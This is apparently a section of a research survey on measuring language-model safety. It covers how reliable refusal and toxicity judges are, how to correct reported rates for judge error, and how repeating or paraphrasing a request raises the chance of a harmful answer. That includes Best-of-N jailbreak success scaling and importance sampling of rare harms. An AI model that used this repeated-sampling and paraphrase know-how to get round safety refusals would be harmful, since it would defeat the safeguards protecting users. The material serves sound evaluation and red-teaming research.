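Their second experiment used no jailbreak. They sent each of the 50 original requests to Llama 2 one hundred times, at the default temperature of the software that ran it, and counted a request as a success if a judge accepted any of the responses. With one response per request, the success rate had been 0% under all three judges. With a hundred, it was 100% under the word list, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the StrongREJECT instructions.

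One of the researchers then checked the results by hand and estimated that about 42% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer. The check was informal and had no written criteria, but it mostly agreed with the StrongREJECT judge about which requests had succeeded. If the estimate is roughly right, about 21 of the 50 requests got a harmful answer from a model that had refused all of them the first time. The word list gave more than twice that number because it also counted incoherent text that included words from the request. With repetition, a judge has a hundred chances to make a mistake on each request, so false positives build up, as the section on repeated requests explains.

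### People

All these comparisons treat human labels as correct, but people disagree and make mistakes. Quan and colleagues' two annotators disagreed on almost one response in ten, even on the seemingly simple question of whether a model had refused. Their kappa was 0.81, compared with 0.80 between the SORRY-Bench classifier and the final human labels. Once a judge agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other, researchers can't use their labels to measure much further improvement.

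The tricks that mislead language models sometimes mislead people too. Gao asked two annotators to check whether 80 of the altered responses were still harmful. They agreed that 75 were, and a second look showed that the other five were as well. In two of those five, the refusal sentence at the start had misled one of the annotators.

Human labels also depend on a written rule, so two judges that follow different rules can disagree without either making an error. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), annotators scored responses from 1 to 5 by how far the model complied, and 3 or more counted as harmful. A response could count as harmful even if its instructions were wrong or its malicious code would not run. Under the StrongREJECT instructions, by contrast, a vague or unconvincing response gets a low score even if the model was willing to answer.

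The main drawback of using human labellers is that reading thousands of responses is slow and can be distressing. After most attacks, nearly all the responses are plain refusals. Researchers therefore look for ways to have people read only the responses that may not be plain refusals, and this selection affects what can be concluded from the labels.

### When people read only flagged responses

*A Coin Flip for Safety* is the largest of these studies, with 6,642 human labels. The researchers sent 100 requests from HarmBench to four models with downloadable weights, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They sent the requests both directly and using four attack methods. A StrongREJECT judge, a trained classifier, scored every response. People then labelled only responses it had flagged as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 themselves and hired annotators for the remaining 4,272. A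 check of 90 of the hired annotators' labels found 95% agreement on whether a response was harmful.

People judged 1,437 of the flagged responses harmful and 5,205 harmless. The paper reports these shares as 78% and 22%, but the counts give 21.6% harmful and 78.4% harmless, so the percentages appear to be swapped. The paper's description of the scores supports the counts, since the number of responses fell at each step from 1 (least harmful) to 5. The StrongREJECT classifier's precision on this sample was therefore about 22%.

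That figure depends on how the researchers built the sample. One of the attacks, Best-of-N, generates up to 10,000 responses per request and uses a judge to pick the most harmful one. Searching so many responses tends to find those the judge gets wrong. In an ordinary test with one response per request, the same classifier could have much higher precision.

The researchers corrected each attack's success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision for that attack. In the case they highlight, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. Much of its apparent advantage came from responses that the judge wrongly labelled harmful. The correction is rough because it applies a precision measured per response to a success rate measured per request. A request with several flagged responses is more likely to have at least one harmful answer than a request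 with one, so the researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses before declaring success.

They then tested four other judges, including the HarmBench classifier, on 2,746 of the labelled responses, half harmful and half harmless. Many of the judges did little better than random guessing, which would be right 50% of the time. On direct requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly labelled only 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses and 58% of those from the larger Gemma model. Combining judges did not eliminate the errors, because on some requests almost all of them agreed on the wrong label.

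Gao found that the same classifier was 90.1% accurate. The two results are compatible because *A Coin Flip for Safety* removed the easy cases before testing. Suppose a judge labels 10,000 responses. It correctly passes 9,000 refusals and flags the other 1,000 responses, of which 500 are harmful. Its accuracy is 95%. If people then label only the 1,000 flagged responses, a second judge that makes the same decisions would be 50% accurate on them, because it would flag them all.

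The "coin flip" describes how judges perform on responses that one judge has already flagged, in a sample balanced between harmful and harmless ones. It doesn't mean that they mislabel half of all responses. The study also can't show how much harm the StrongREJECT classifier missed, because nobody read the responses it passed. But attack success rates count only flagged responses, so poor precision is a serious problem for them. It matters less for a plain refusal rate on direct requests, where most responses are easy to label.

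### Correcting a rate for judge error

If a tester knows how often a judge errs, the true rate can be estimated from the reported one. Let $\theta$ be the true share of harmful responses and $p$ the share that the judge flags. The judge flags some harmful responses correctly and some harmless ones by mistake, so

$$p = \text{recall} \times \theta + \text{FPR} \times (1 - \theta)$$

where FPR is the false-positive rate. Solving for $\theta$ gives

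$$\theta = \frac{p - \text{FPR}}{\text{recall} - \text{FPR}}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes using it for language-model judges and estimating their error rates from a human-labelled sample.

Suppose that 2% of a model's responses are harmful, and that the judge has a recall of 97% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Out of 1,000 responses, 20 are harmful and the judge catches about 19 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 harmless ones. The reported rate is

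$$0.97 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.98 = 0.0684$$

or 6.8%, more than three times the true rate. A seemingly good judge has a precision of only 28% here, because harmless responses vastly outnumber harmful ones. The correction recovers the true rate:

$$\theta = \frac{0.0684 - 0.05}{0.97 - 0.05} = \frac{0.0184}{0.92} = 0.02$$

In practice the error rates are also estimates, and when harm is rare the corrected rate is very sensitive to the false-positive rate. If the tester put the false-positive rate at 6% instead of 5%, the corrected rate would be 0.9%. At 4%, it would be 3.1%. Measuring a false-positive rate of 5% to within one percentage point takes about 2,000 human-labelled harmless responses, ten times as many responses as Quan and colleagues labelled in total. An error in recall would matter much less. With a recall of 87%, the corrected rate would be 2.2%.

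Gao recommends the simpler correction of multiplying by precision. On the 596 responses, this turns the HarmBench classifier's 53% into 44%, close to the 45% that human labellers found. But it doesn't correct for harmful responses that the judge misses, so Qwen2.5-7B's 8% would stay at about 8%. It also fails if a tester reuses the precision on a set with a different share of harmful responses. The classifier's false-positive rate on Gao's data was about 16%. If only 2% of responses were harmful, a judge with the classifier's error rates would report 17.6%, and multiplying by the old precision of 83.5% would give 14.7%. The Rogan–Gladen formula would still give 2%, as long as the error rates stayed the same.

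A judge's error rates may differ between models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing them across models assumes the judge behaves the same way for each, and the results from *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggest that it often doesn't. Suppose two models each give harmful responses 2% of the time, but the judge's false-positive rate is 5% for one and 10% for the other. The measured rates would be 6.8% and 11.7%, and the second model would look much less safe only because of its writing style. The safest approach is to label a sample from every model and attack in the comparison.

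The formula also needs a judge that is better than chance, meaning that its recall is higher than its false-positive rate. If the two are close, the denominator is nearly zero and small errors in the estimates cause large changes in the result. If the reported rate is lower than the false-positive rate, the corrected rate is negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI peer review, replaces such results with zero. A zero obtained this way means that the harm is too rare to distinguish from the judge's errors, not that there is none.

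A reported rate of zero can be just as uninformative if the judge has low recall. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that detected about a fifth of the known kinds of fault in AI agents and reported no faults in one set of conversations. The formula cannot correct that zero, because there are no flagged cases to scale up. A tester who gets a harmful-response rate near zero therefore needs people to read some of the responses the judge passed.

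## How is toxic content measured?

A refusal rate does not measure abusive language, because a model can write an insult when there is nothing it should refuse, or use offensive words while refusing a request. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) gives an example of a model that completed an insult begun in the prompt, then declined to engage with that kind of language. A judge that checks only for refusals would probably count this response as safe.

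Toxicity scores are low for dangerous text that contains nothing offensive, such as polite instructions for making a poison. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) compared a toxicity scorer with a safety classifier and concluded that toxicity and unsafety are related but distinct. Offensive language in a request also isn't enough reason to refuse it. A user may want a hateful comment rewritten in neutral words, and *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) counts refusing such a task as an error if the task is legitimate.

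Researchers have mostly measured toxicity with the Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. It takes a short text and returns a score from 0 to 1. Jigsaw defines toxic comments as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable ones that are likely to make people leave a discussion. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study the service.

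### RealToxicityPrompts

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) introduced the standard method in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages linked on Reddit, with 25,000 from each quarter of the Perspective scale, because a random sample would have contained little toxic text. They used the first half of each sentence, about 12 tokens, as a prompt. Around 22,000 of these prompts scored at least 0.5 and counted as toxic themselves. Each model generated 25 continuations of every prompt, up to 20 tokens long, and Perspective scored them all.

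Two measures summarise the scores. Let $t(x_{ij})$ be the score of continuation $j$ of prompt $i$, and let $N$ be the number of prompts:

$$\text{expected maximum toxicity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j \le 25} t(x_{ij})$$

$$\text{toxicity probability} = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\left\{ i : \max_{j \le 25} t(x_{ij}) \ge 0.5 \right\}$$

Expected maximum toxicity is the score of each prompt's most toxic continuation, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more.

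All five models in the study were early base models. GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 48% on non-toxic prompts, compared with 0.75 and 88% on toxic prompts. With no prompt, its toxicity probability was 33%. The prompts made no requests, so the models had nothing to refuse.

The chance that any one continuation is toxic is much lower than these percentages. Suppose that each has a 2% chance of passing 0.5, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 25 does so is

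$$1 - 0.98^{25} \approx 0.40$$

so about 40% of prompts would count as toxic failures. With ten continuations per prompt, as in Jain and colleagues' study, the figure would be 18%, and with five it would be 10%. Toxicity probabilities are therefore comparable only between tests that use the same number of continuations. Some studies also report the toxic fraction, the share of all continuations that pass 0.5, whose expected value doesn't depend on that number.

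The calculation also assumes that every prompt is equally risky. If 2% of prompts always led to toxic text and the rest never did, the toxic fraction and the toxicity probability would both be 2%. Real prompts seem to fall between these extremes. A replication, *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), found that 4.2% of GPT-2's individual continuations passed 0.5. If every prompt carried that same risk, the toxicity probability would be 66%, well above the 48% that Gehman and colleagues measured on non-toxic prompts. The two set-ups may differ in other ways, but the gap is consistent with some prompts being much riskier than others. Gehman and colleagues also found 1,225 prompts that drew at least one continuation scoring 0.9 or more from each of the five models.

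### Errors in the scores

Perspective was trained on online comments, and it seems to be less accurate on text that models write. When Gehman and colleagues checked small samples by hand, they agreed with it on 88% of web documents but only 80% of GPT-2's continuations.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, combined three methods to lower toxicity scores: removing toxic text from the training data, steering the model's output during generation, and discarding continuations that a separate classifier flagged. Together these cut the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 44% to 1%. Human raters also found the resulting models less toxic. But once the researchers had applied strong measures, most of the continuations that still scored above 0.75 were false positives, because precision falls when real cases become rare.

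Many of the false positives mentioned minority groups. For the model trained on the most heavily filtered data, 30.2% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Words for these groups are common in abusive comments, so a classifier can learn to treat them as signs of abuse.

Dialect has a similar effect. Welbl and colleagues prompted their unmodified model with tweets in African-American English and in white-aligned English. Based on Perspective's scores, the toxicity probability was 72% for the African-American English prompts and 59% for the white-aligned ones. Human raters gave the continuations nearly equal average scores, 0.11 and 0.10. They rated only 100 samples per group, so they could have missed a small difference, but their ratings do not support the 13-point gap.

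Filtering can also make models worse at handling language by and about marginalised groups. The filtered models in the study became worse at predicting all kinds of text, especially text associated with these groups. Hartmann and colleagues add that some developers have used Perspective both to filter training data and to grade the finished models. A model that has learned the classifier's errors can then score well because of them.

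Perspective also misses abuse. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. They also cite a finding that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit absent from its published documentation. A 20-token continuation usually fits within that limit, but many chat answers don't, and an insult past that point would not affect the score. Welbl and colleagues point out that cutting a continuation off after a fixed number of tokens can leave part of a word that looks like a swear word.

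Even a correct score is easy to misread as the probability that a text is toxic, which is how Gehman and colleagues interpreted it. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set in which half the texts were toxic. On such a set, a score of 0.9 would mean a 90% chance that a text is toxic. If only 2% of a model's responses are toxic, and its toxic and non-toxic responses otherwise resemble those in Jigsaw's set, the same score would mean a chance of about 16%.

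### Scores that change over time

Jigsaw retrained Perspective repeatedly and did not announce every update. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used Perspective to rescore the unchanged RealToxicityPrompts texts in February 2023. The number of prompts scored as toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper calls this a 49% decrease, but the counts give 46%.

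The researchers then rescored the stored outputs of 37 models on HELM, Stanford's general benchmark of language models. HELM's toxicity results were less than a year old, but the toxic fraction changed for 13 models, and 24 models moved in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd, although its toxic fraction fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%. The models' toxic fractions were so close that a small change in the scorer reordered them.

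Rescoring only the continuations creates another error. Under the old labels, the "toxic" group includes about 10,000 prompts that the newer version scores as non-toxic. These milder prompts tend to produce less toxic continuations, so they lower the group's average toxicity and make models look safer. Pozzobon and colleagues therefore recommend rescoring both prompts and continuations whenever a study compares new results with old ones.

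Measuring toxicity with Perspective will soon be impossible. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* states that Perspective will remain active until December 31, 2026, and that Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access in February. Jigsaw attributes the closure to lower demand for a standalone tool and will not help users move to another one.

After Perspective closes, nobody will be able to use it to score a new model or check an old result. A tester who scores a 2027 model with another classifier and compares the score with a published 2024 figure will not know how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the classifiers. The tester can solve this by running the new classifier on both models' outputs, but only if the earlier researchers released the 2024 outputs.

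Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can score the same texts with a new classifier to see where it disagrees with Perspective. The published scores are a fixed reference, but they don't show how Perspective would have scored a new answer.

### What replaces Perspective

One option is Detoxify, a classifier with downloadable weights, which lets a tester keep the same version indefinitely and avoid unannounced changes. However, it was trained on Jigsaw's data, and according to its documentation, it treats profanity as toxic whatever the writer's intent. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI can change the model behind it, so results could drift again.

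General language models can also judge toxicity, and *TriEval* (2026) uses one to avoid depending on Perspective. These judges have their own biases. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared seven language models with human ratings of news comments and found that all seven flagged comments containing "you" too often. Among comments that people considered non-toxic, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without the word and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%.

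Chat models often address the user as "you", so this bias could badly distort their scores. But Yue and Vance did not find it when Haiku labelled conversations between people and chatbots, so it may be limited to discussions between people. Either way, replacing Perspective with a language model may swap one set of errors for another. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or a calibrated open-weight classifier reported alongside them.

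### Toxicity rates for recent chat models

Three studies from 2026 report toxicity rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta. Two of them took prompts from DecodingTrust, a 2023 collection of tests that reuses part of RealToxicityPrompts. The third, *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026), used ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave the model a neutral system prompt and counted a response as toxic if it scored at least 0.5.

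| Study | Prompts | Reported toxicity rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | DecodingTrust, non-toxic | 2.6% |
| Kini and colleagues | DecodingTrust, toxic | 3.2% |
| *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* | ToxiGen | 39.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | DecodingTrust, toxic | 62.8% |

The rates of 3.2% and 62.8% are for the same model and apparently the same kind of prompt. Zhang and colleagues describe their 62.8% as an average toxicity score, but it can't be an average because they report a maximum of 0.56. They may have counted prompts with at least one toxic continuation among several. If each continuation had a 3.2% chance of being toxic, about 56% of prompts would have at least one toxic continuation in 25, which is close to 62.8%. Differences in how the two teams presented the prompts could also explain part of the gap.

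Comparisons within a study are more reliable than comparisons between studies. Zhang and colleagues also tested the base version of the Llama model, whose toxicity rate was 20.3% on non-toxic prompts and 98.8% on toxic ones. By their measure, chat training therefore removed most of the toxicity on non-toxic prompts and about a third of it on toxic ones. Kini and colleagues found a rate of 28.3% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, about nine times the rate for the Llama model.

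Kini and colleagues mainly studied whether training models to reason step by step changes their behaviour. They compared the Qwen model with two reasoning models of the same size. The model trained on worked examples of reasoning had a toxicity rate of 40.3%, while the model trained on the outputs of a stronger model had a rate of 7.7%. Several other reasoning models were more toxic than their paired chat models.

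A model can also get a low toxicity score by writing very little. In Jain and colleagues' test of 62 models in 17 languages, the model with the lowest toxicity among three multilingual families wrote about 96 characters per response, compared with 524 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. They suspected that its short, poor answers explained its low score. A model that politely refused everything would also score low, so toxicity rates, like refusal rates, should be reported with a measure of usefulness.

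The older non-toxic prompts no longer distinguish well between good chat models, since even a small model from 2024 has a toxicity rate under 3%. The toxic ones do distinguish between small models, and they can reveal changes after further training if the tester scores both versions with the same classifier. But the older prompts are half-sentences from the web, which few people ask a chat model to finish. *Realistic Evaluation of Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2024) instead selected 2,546 prompts from more than a million real conversations with chat models. These elicited considerably more toxicity than ToxiGen prompts of similar toxicity, though some were deliberate jailbreaks.

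There is much less evidence about the leading models. Kini and colleagues tested no model larger than 14 billion parameters. They also reviewed developers' reports on eight models or model families, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5, and found no toxicity evaluation in any of them.

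## What happens when the same request is asked many times?

A chat model can refuse a request and then comply with it a minute later, even when the wording and settings are the same. A test that collects one response per request will usually miss this. But users can ask again, and a popular service may receive much the same request from thousands of people.

### How often refusals flip

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 requests from AdvBench and HarmBench to four chat models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Every model answered every request five times at each of four temperatures, using a different seed (the number that fixes the random draws) each time. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, labelled the 70,080 responses as refusal, partial help or compliance. A request "flipped" if its five labels were not all the same.

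| Model | Requests that flipped at temperature 0 | Requests that flipped at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |
| Average | 7.8% | 19.4% |

Across all 20 responses to each request, 24.9% of requests flipped, but only 11.4% did when partial help was counted as refusal. In more than half of the flipped requests, the model moved only between refusing and giving partial help. Higher temperatures led to more flips but not more compliance. Compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, and Larsen suspects this was because the responses had become less coherent.

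Flips were also concentrated in certain topics. For Llama, 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted text were unstable, meaning fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreed. None of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable. A test set with many copyright requests would therefore make a model look much less consistent than one with few.

For Llama, the label of a single response matched the majority label of all five responses for 98.7% of requests at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen recommends one response per request at temperature 0 and more at higher temperatures. This is good advice for finding out how a model usually responds, but it doesn't help much with detecting rare harmful responses, because a model that complies once in a thousand tries will almost always show a majority of refusals.

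### Different answers at temperature 0

At temperature 0 a model decodes greedily, so in theory it always gives the same answer. In Larsen's test, Llama's five answers were identical for 73.4% of requests, but Qwen 2.5's were identical for only 17.6%.

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the total. A computer that kept only three digits would calculate (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because it would round 100.4 down to 100 after each addition. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101.

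Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which numbers are added. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the same request can get different results in different batches, even when the calculation is perfectly repeatable for a given batch. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes the resulting variation in hosted models at temperature 0. The company identified batching as the main source of this variation and released software that avoids it, which serving systems have begun to adopt, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026).

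The rounding differences are tiny, and most have no effect on the text. But *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that they can change which token ranks first when two scores are nearly equal. The model then builds on a different token, and the two answers can diverge. If one of the nearly tied tokens begins a refusal and the other begins a compliant answer, the model can refuse the request in one run and comply in another.

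Some of the flips at temperature 0 came from the judge. Haiku ran at its default temperature, so it could give the same text different labels. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to 154 requests, and Haiku gave mixed labels to nine of these, which account for nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips. If Haiku was equally inconsistent on all 876 requests, it would have caused about 51 of the 81. Llama gave five identical answers to 643 requests, and Haiku gave mixed labels to only one of these. Larsen could not run this check on the other two models, so the 7.8% average is an upper estimate of how often the models themselves changed their decision.

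### How small probabilities add up

Let $p$ be the harm probability of a request. If each try is an independent sample, the chance of at least one harmful answer in $K$ tries is

$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

If a model complies with a request with probability $p$ on each try, the probability that it complies at least once in $n$ tries is $1 - (1 - p)^n$. With $p$ at 1%, this is 63% for 100 tries. The formula assumes that every try starts a new conversation. If a user keeps arguing in the same conversation, the model's earlier refusals become part of its input, which changes the probability that it complies.

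The same calculation applies when the requests come from different people. If a service receives a million requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, it will give one harmful answer a day on average, and at least one on 63% of days.

It is tempting to put a model's average harm probability into the formula, but this generally gives too high a result. Suppose that the average is 1%. If every request has a harm probability of exactly 1%, then 100 tries produce a harmful answer for 63% of requests. If half the requests have a probability of 2% and the other half have zero, the result is

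$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - 0.98^{100}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0 \approx 0.43$$

or 43% of requests, and no number of tries would raise it above 50%. Extra tries are wasted on a request that has already produced a harmful answer, and useless on one that never will.

In Arena's test of agents, models complied in about 15% of runs. If that chance had been the same for every request and model, they would have complied at least once in five tries for 56% of requests, nearly twice the measured 28.8%. Compliance must therefore have been concentrated in certain requests, certain models or both.

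A tester who sees no harmful answers at all can still set an upper limit on $p$. The chance of $n$ harmless samples in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model gives only harmless answers when asked the same request n times, the rule of three says with 95% confidence that the probability of a harmful answer is below about 3/n. After 100 harmless answers, that limit is about 3%. This is a weak guarantee, since a request with a 3% probability would almost certainly produce a harmful answer in the next 200 tries. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million harmless answers to that one request.

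If a model gives harmless answers to 300 different requests, each asked once, the rule of three puts the average probability of a harmful answer at no more than about 1%. The result reveals very little about any one request, because the tester sampled each only once. A request that produces a harmful answer half the time could easily have produced a harmless one on its only try.

Small samples can also make a fairly common failure look absent. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) repeated each prompt 100 times and found failures in about 5.5% of responses at temperature 0, while its estimates from a few repetitions were close to zero. A request with a 5.5% failure rate has a 57% chance of producing no failures in ten tries.

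### Ten thousand answers to each request

Angell and colleagues ran the largest test of plain repetition. Without using any jailbreak, they sampled 10,000 answers to each of the 313 StrongREJECT requests from five chat models at temperature 1. They scored every answer with the StrongREJECT classifier and counted a score of at least 0.75 out of 1 as harmful. For comparison, they collected one greedy answer per request.

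| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Olmo's greedy answer was harmful for one of the 313 requests, but in 10,000 tries it gave at least one harmful answer to 56 of them. An ordinary test would find almost no difference between Olmo and Llama-3.1-8B, because both refuse nearly everything the first time. With enough repetition, Llama gives harmful answers to about four times as many requests as Olmo does.

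Which model ranks as safer also depends on the number of tries. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 samples it gave them to more. This can happen when one model has a few fairly risky requests and the other has many slightly risky ones. Suppose that on each try, model A has a 1% chance of giving a harmful answer to a fifth of requests, model B has a 0.1% chance on three fifths, and both have no chance on the rest. In ten tries, A gives a harmful answer to 1.9% of requests and B to 0.6%. In 10,000 tries, A reaches 20% and B reaches 60%. Safety comparisons between models should therefore include the number of tries.

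Judge errors could explain part of the increase. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, then with 10,000 answers per request it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if every answer were harmless. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, most of the responses that a StrongREJECT classifier flagged were harmless, although that sample came largely from attacks that searched for high scores.

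Even if every harmful label for Olmo were wrong, and the classifier made mistakes at the same rate on the other models, its errors would explain only 17.9% of requests for each model, far below Llama's 74.0%. This is not conclusive, because a classifier's error rate can differ between models, but it would have to be much less accurate on Llama's answers than on Olmo's to explain the gap.

Small changes in wording can also change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3, a model from xAI, paraphrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. The paraphrases were not designed as attacks, but some changed the probability by several orders of magnitude. For Phi-4, the probability for one request rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. For 100 requests, they then sampled 100 answers to the original wording and to the paraphrase with the highest estimated risk.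 The share of requests with a harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4.

These are the worst of 25 paraphrases, so an average user's wording would raise the risk less. But they show that a harm probability applies only to the exact wording tested. If a thousand people ask for the same thing in their own words, a tester can't predict the result by sampling responses to one wording a thousand times.

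### Estimating rare harm with fewer samples

Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, and it still isn't enough to measure the rarest harms precisely. If 10 of the 10,000 answers are harmful, the true probability could plausibly be between about 5 and 18 in 10,000. If none are, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in 10,000 for the true probability.

Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events. They sample from a second model, called the proposal model, which gives harmful answers much more often than the model under test. They then give each harmful answer a weight to correct for how much more likely the proposal model was to write it. If $P$ is the probability under the tested model, $Q$ the probability under the proposal model, and $h$ the judge's label, the estimate from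 $k$ answers to request $c$ is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P(x_i \mid c)}{Q(x_i \mid c)}\,h(x_i, c), \qquad x_i \sim Q(\,\cdot \mid c)$$

The estimate is right on average because $Q$ cancels out:

$$\sum_x Q(x \mid c)\,\frac{P(x \mid c)}{Q(x \mid c)}\,h(x, c) = \sum_x P(x \mid c)\,h(x, c)$$

The right-hand side is the harm probability of the request.

Suppose that the tested model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the proposal model does so once in five. To keep the example simple, suppose also that every harmful answer is 2,000 times as likely under the proposal model, so each has a weight of 1/2,000. In 500 samples the proposal model writes about 100 harmful answers, and the estimate is

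$$\frac{100 \times \tfrac{1}{2000}}{500} = \frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

With 500 samples from the tested model itself, the tester would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answer at all.

In the experiments, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from 10,000 direct samples. The researchers report that 500 samples are enough to estimate harm probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that probability, however, 10,000 direct samples contain only about one harmful answer per request, so the direct estimates are a poor check on the method. The agreement is more convincing for requests with higher harm probabilities.

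The proposal model must be able to produce every harmful answer the tested model could give. If it almost never writes one kind, the estimate will usually be too low, but it will occasionally be far too high because such an answer gets a huge weight when it does appear. The method also needs the exact probability of each answer under both models, and the researchers' version needs the tested model's weights. Outsiders therefore can't use it on most hosted models, but developers could use it on their own.

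Estimates for single requests can also help predict the risk from new ones. Let $F(\tau)$ be the share of requests with a harm probability of at most $\tau$. The chance that at least one of $n$ new requests exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

Angell and colleagues estimated $F$ from 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases and predicted the results for the other 70% well. In real use, though, new requests may not resemble the ones they tested.

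### Predicting the effect of more tries

A tester who has made 100 tries per request may want to know what would happen after 1,000 or 10,000. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, make this prediction by assuming that the harm probabilities of different requests follow a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The density at $p$ is

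$$\frac{p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

where $B(\alpha,\beta)$ is the constant that makes the total probability 1.

Let $S(K)$ be the share of requests with no harmful answer after $K$ tries. A request with harm probability $p$ survives $K$ tries with probability $(1-p)^K$. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives

$$S(K) = \int_0^1 (1-p)^K\,\frac{p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}}{B(\alpha,\beta)}\,dp = \frac{B(\alpha,\beta+K)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

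The extra factor $(1-p)^K$ simply turns $\beta$ into $\beta + K$. Written with the gamma function $\Gamma$, which extends factorials to fractions, this is

$$S(K) = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+K)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+K)} \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,K^{-\alpha}$$

for large $K$, because the second fraction approaches $K^{-\alpha}$. The result is a power law, in which multiplying the number of tries by a fixed factor always divides the surviving share by the same amount. With $\alpha = 0.5$, for example, a hundred times as many tries leave a tenth as many requests without a harmful answer.

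The exponent depends only on $\alpha$ because, after $K$ tries, the requests that have not yet produced a harmful response are mostly those with a harm probability below about $1/K$. The density of harm probabilities near zero is proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}$, so the share of requests below $1/K$ is proportional to $K^{-\alpha}$. If every request had the same harm probability, the share with no harmful response would fall exponentially, which is much faster.

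Feng and colleagues tested the prediction model on 159 HarmBench requests, using all 12 combinations of three jailbreak methods, two chat models and two judges. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the attack success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The simpler method of putting each request's success rate in the first 100 tries into $1-(1-p)^K$ had an average error of 12.04 points, largely because it gives a request with no successes in 100 tries zero chance of ever having one.

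The Beta distribution passed the statistical check in nine of the 12 combinations. The researchers also found that the ranking of attack methods can change with repeated attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a hosted OpenAI model, one method was less successful than another on the first try but more successful by the fifteenth.

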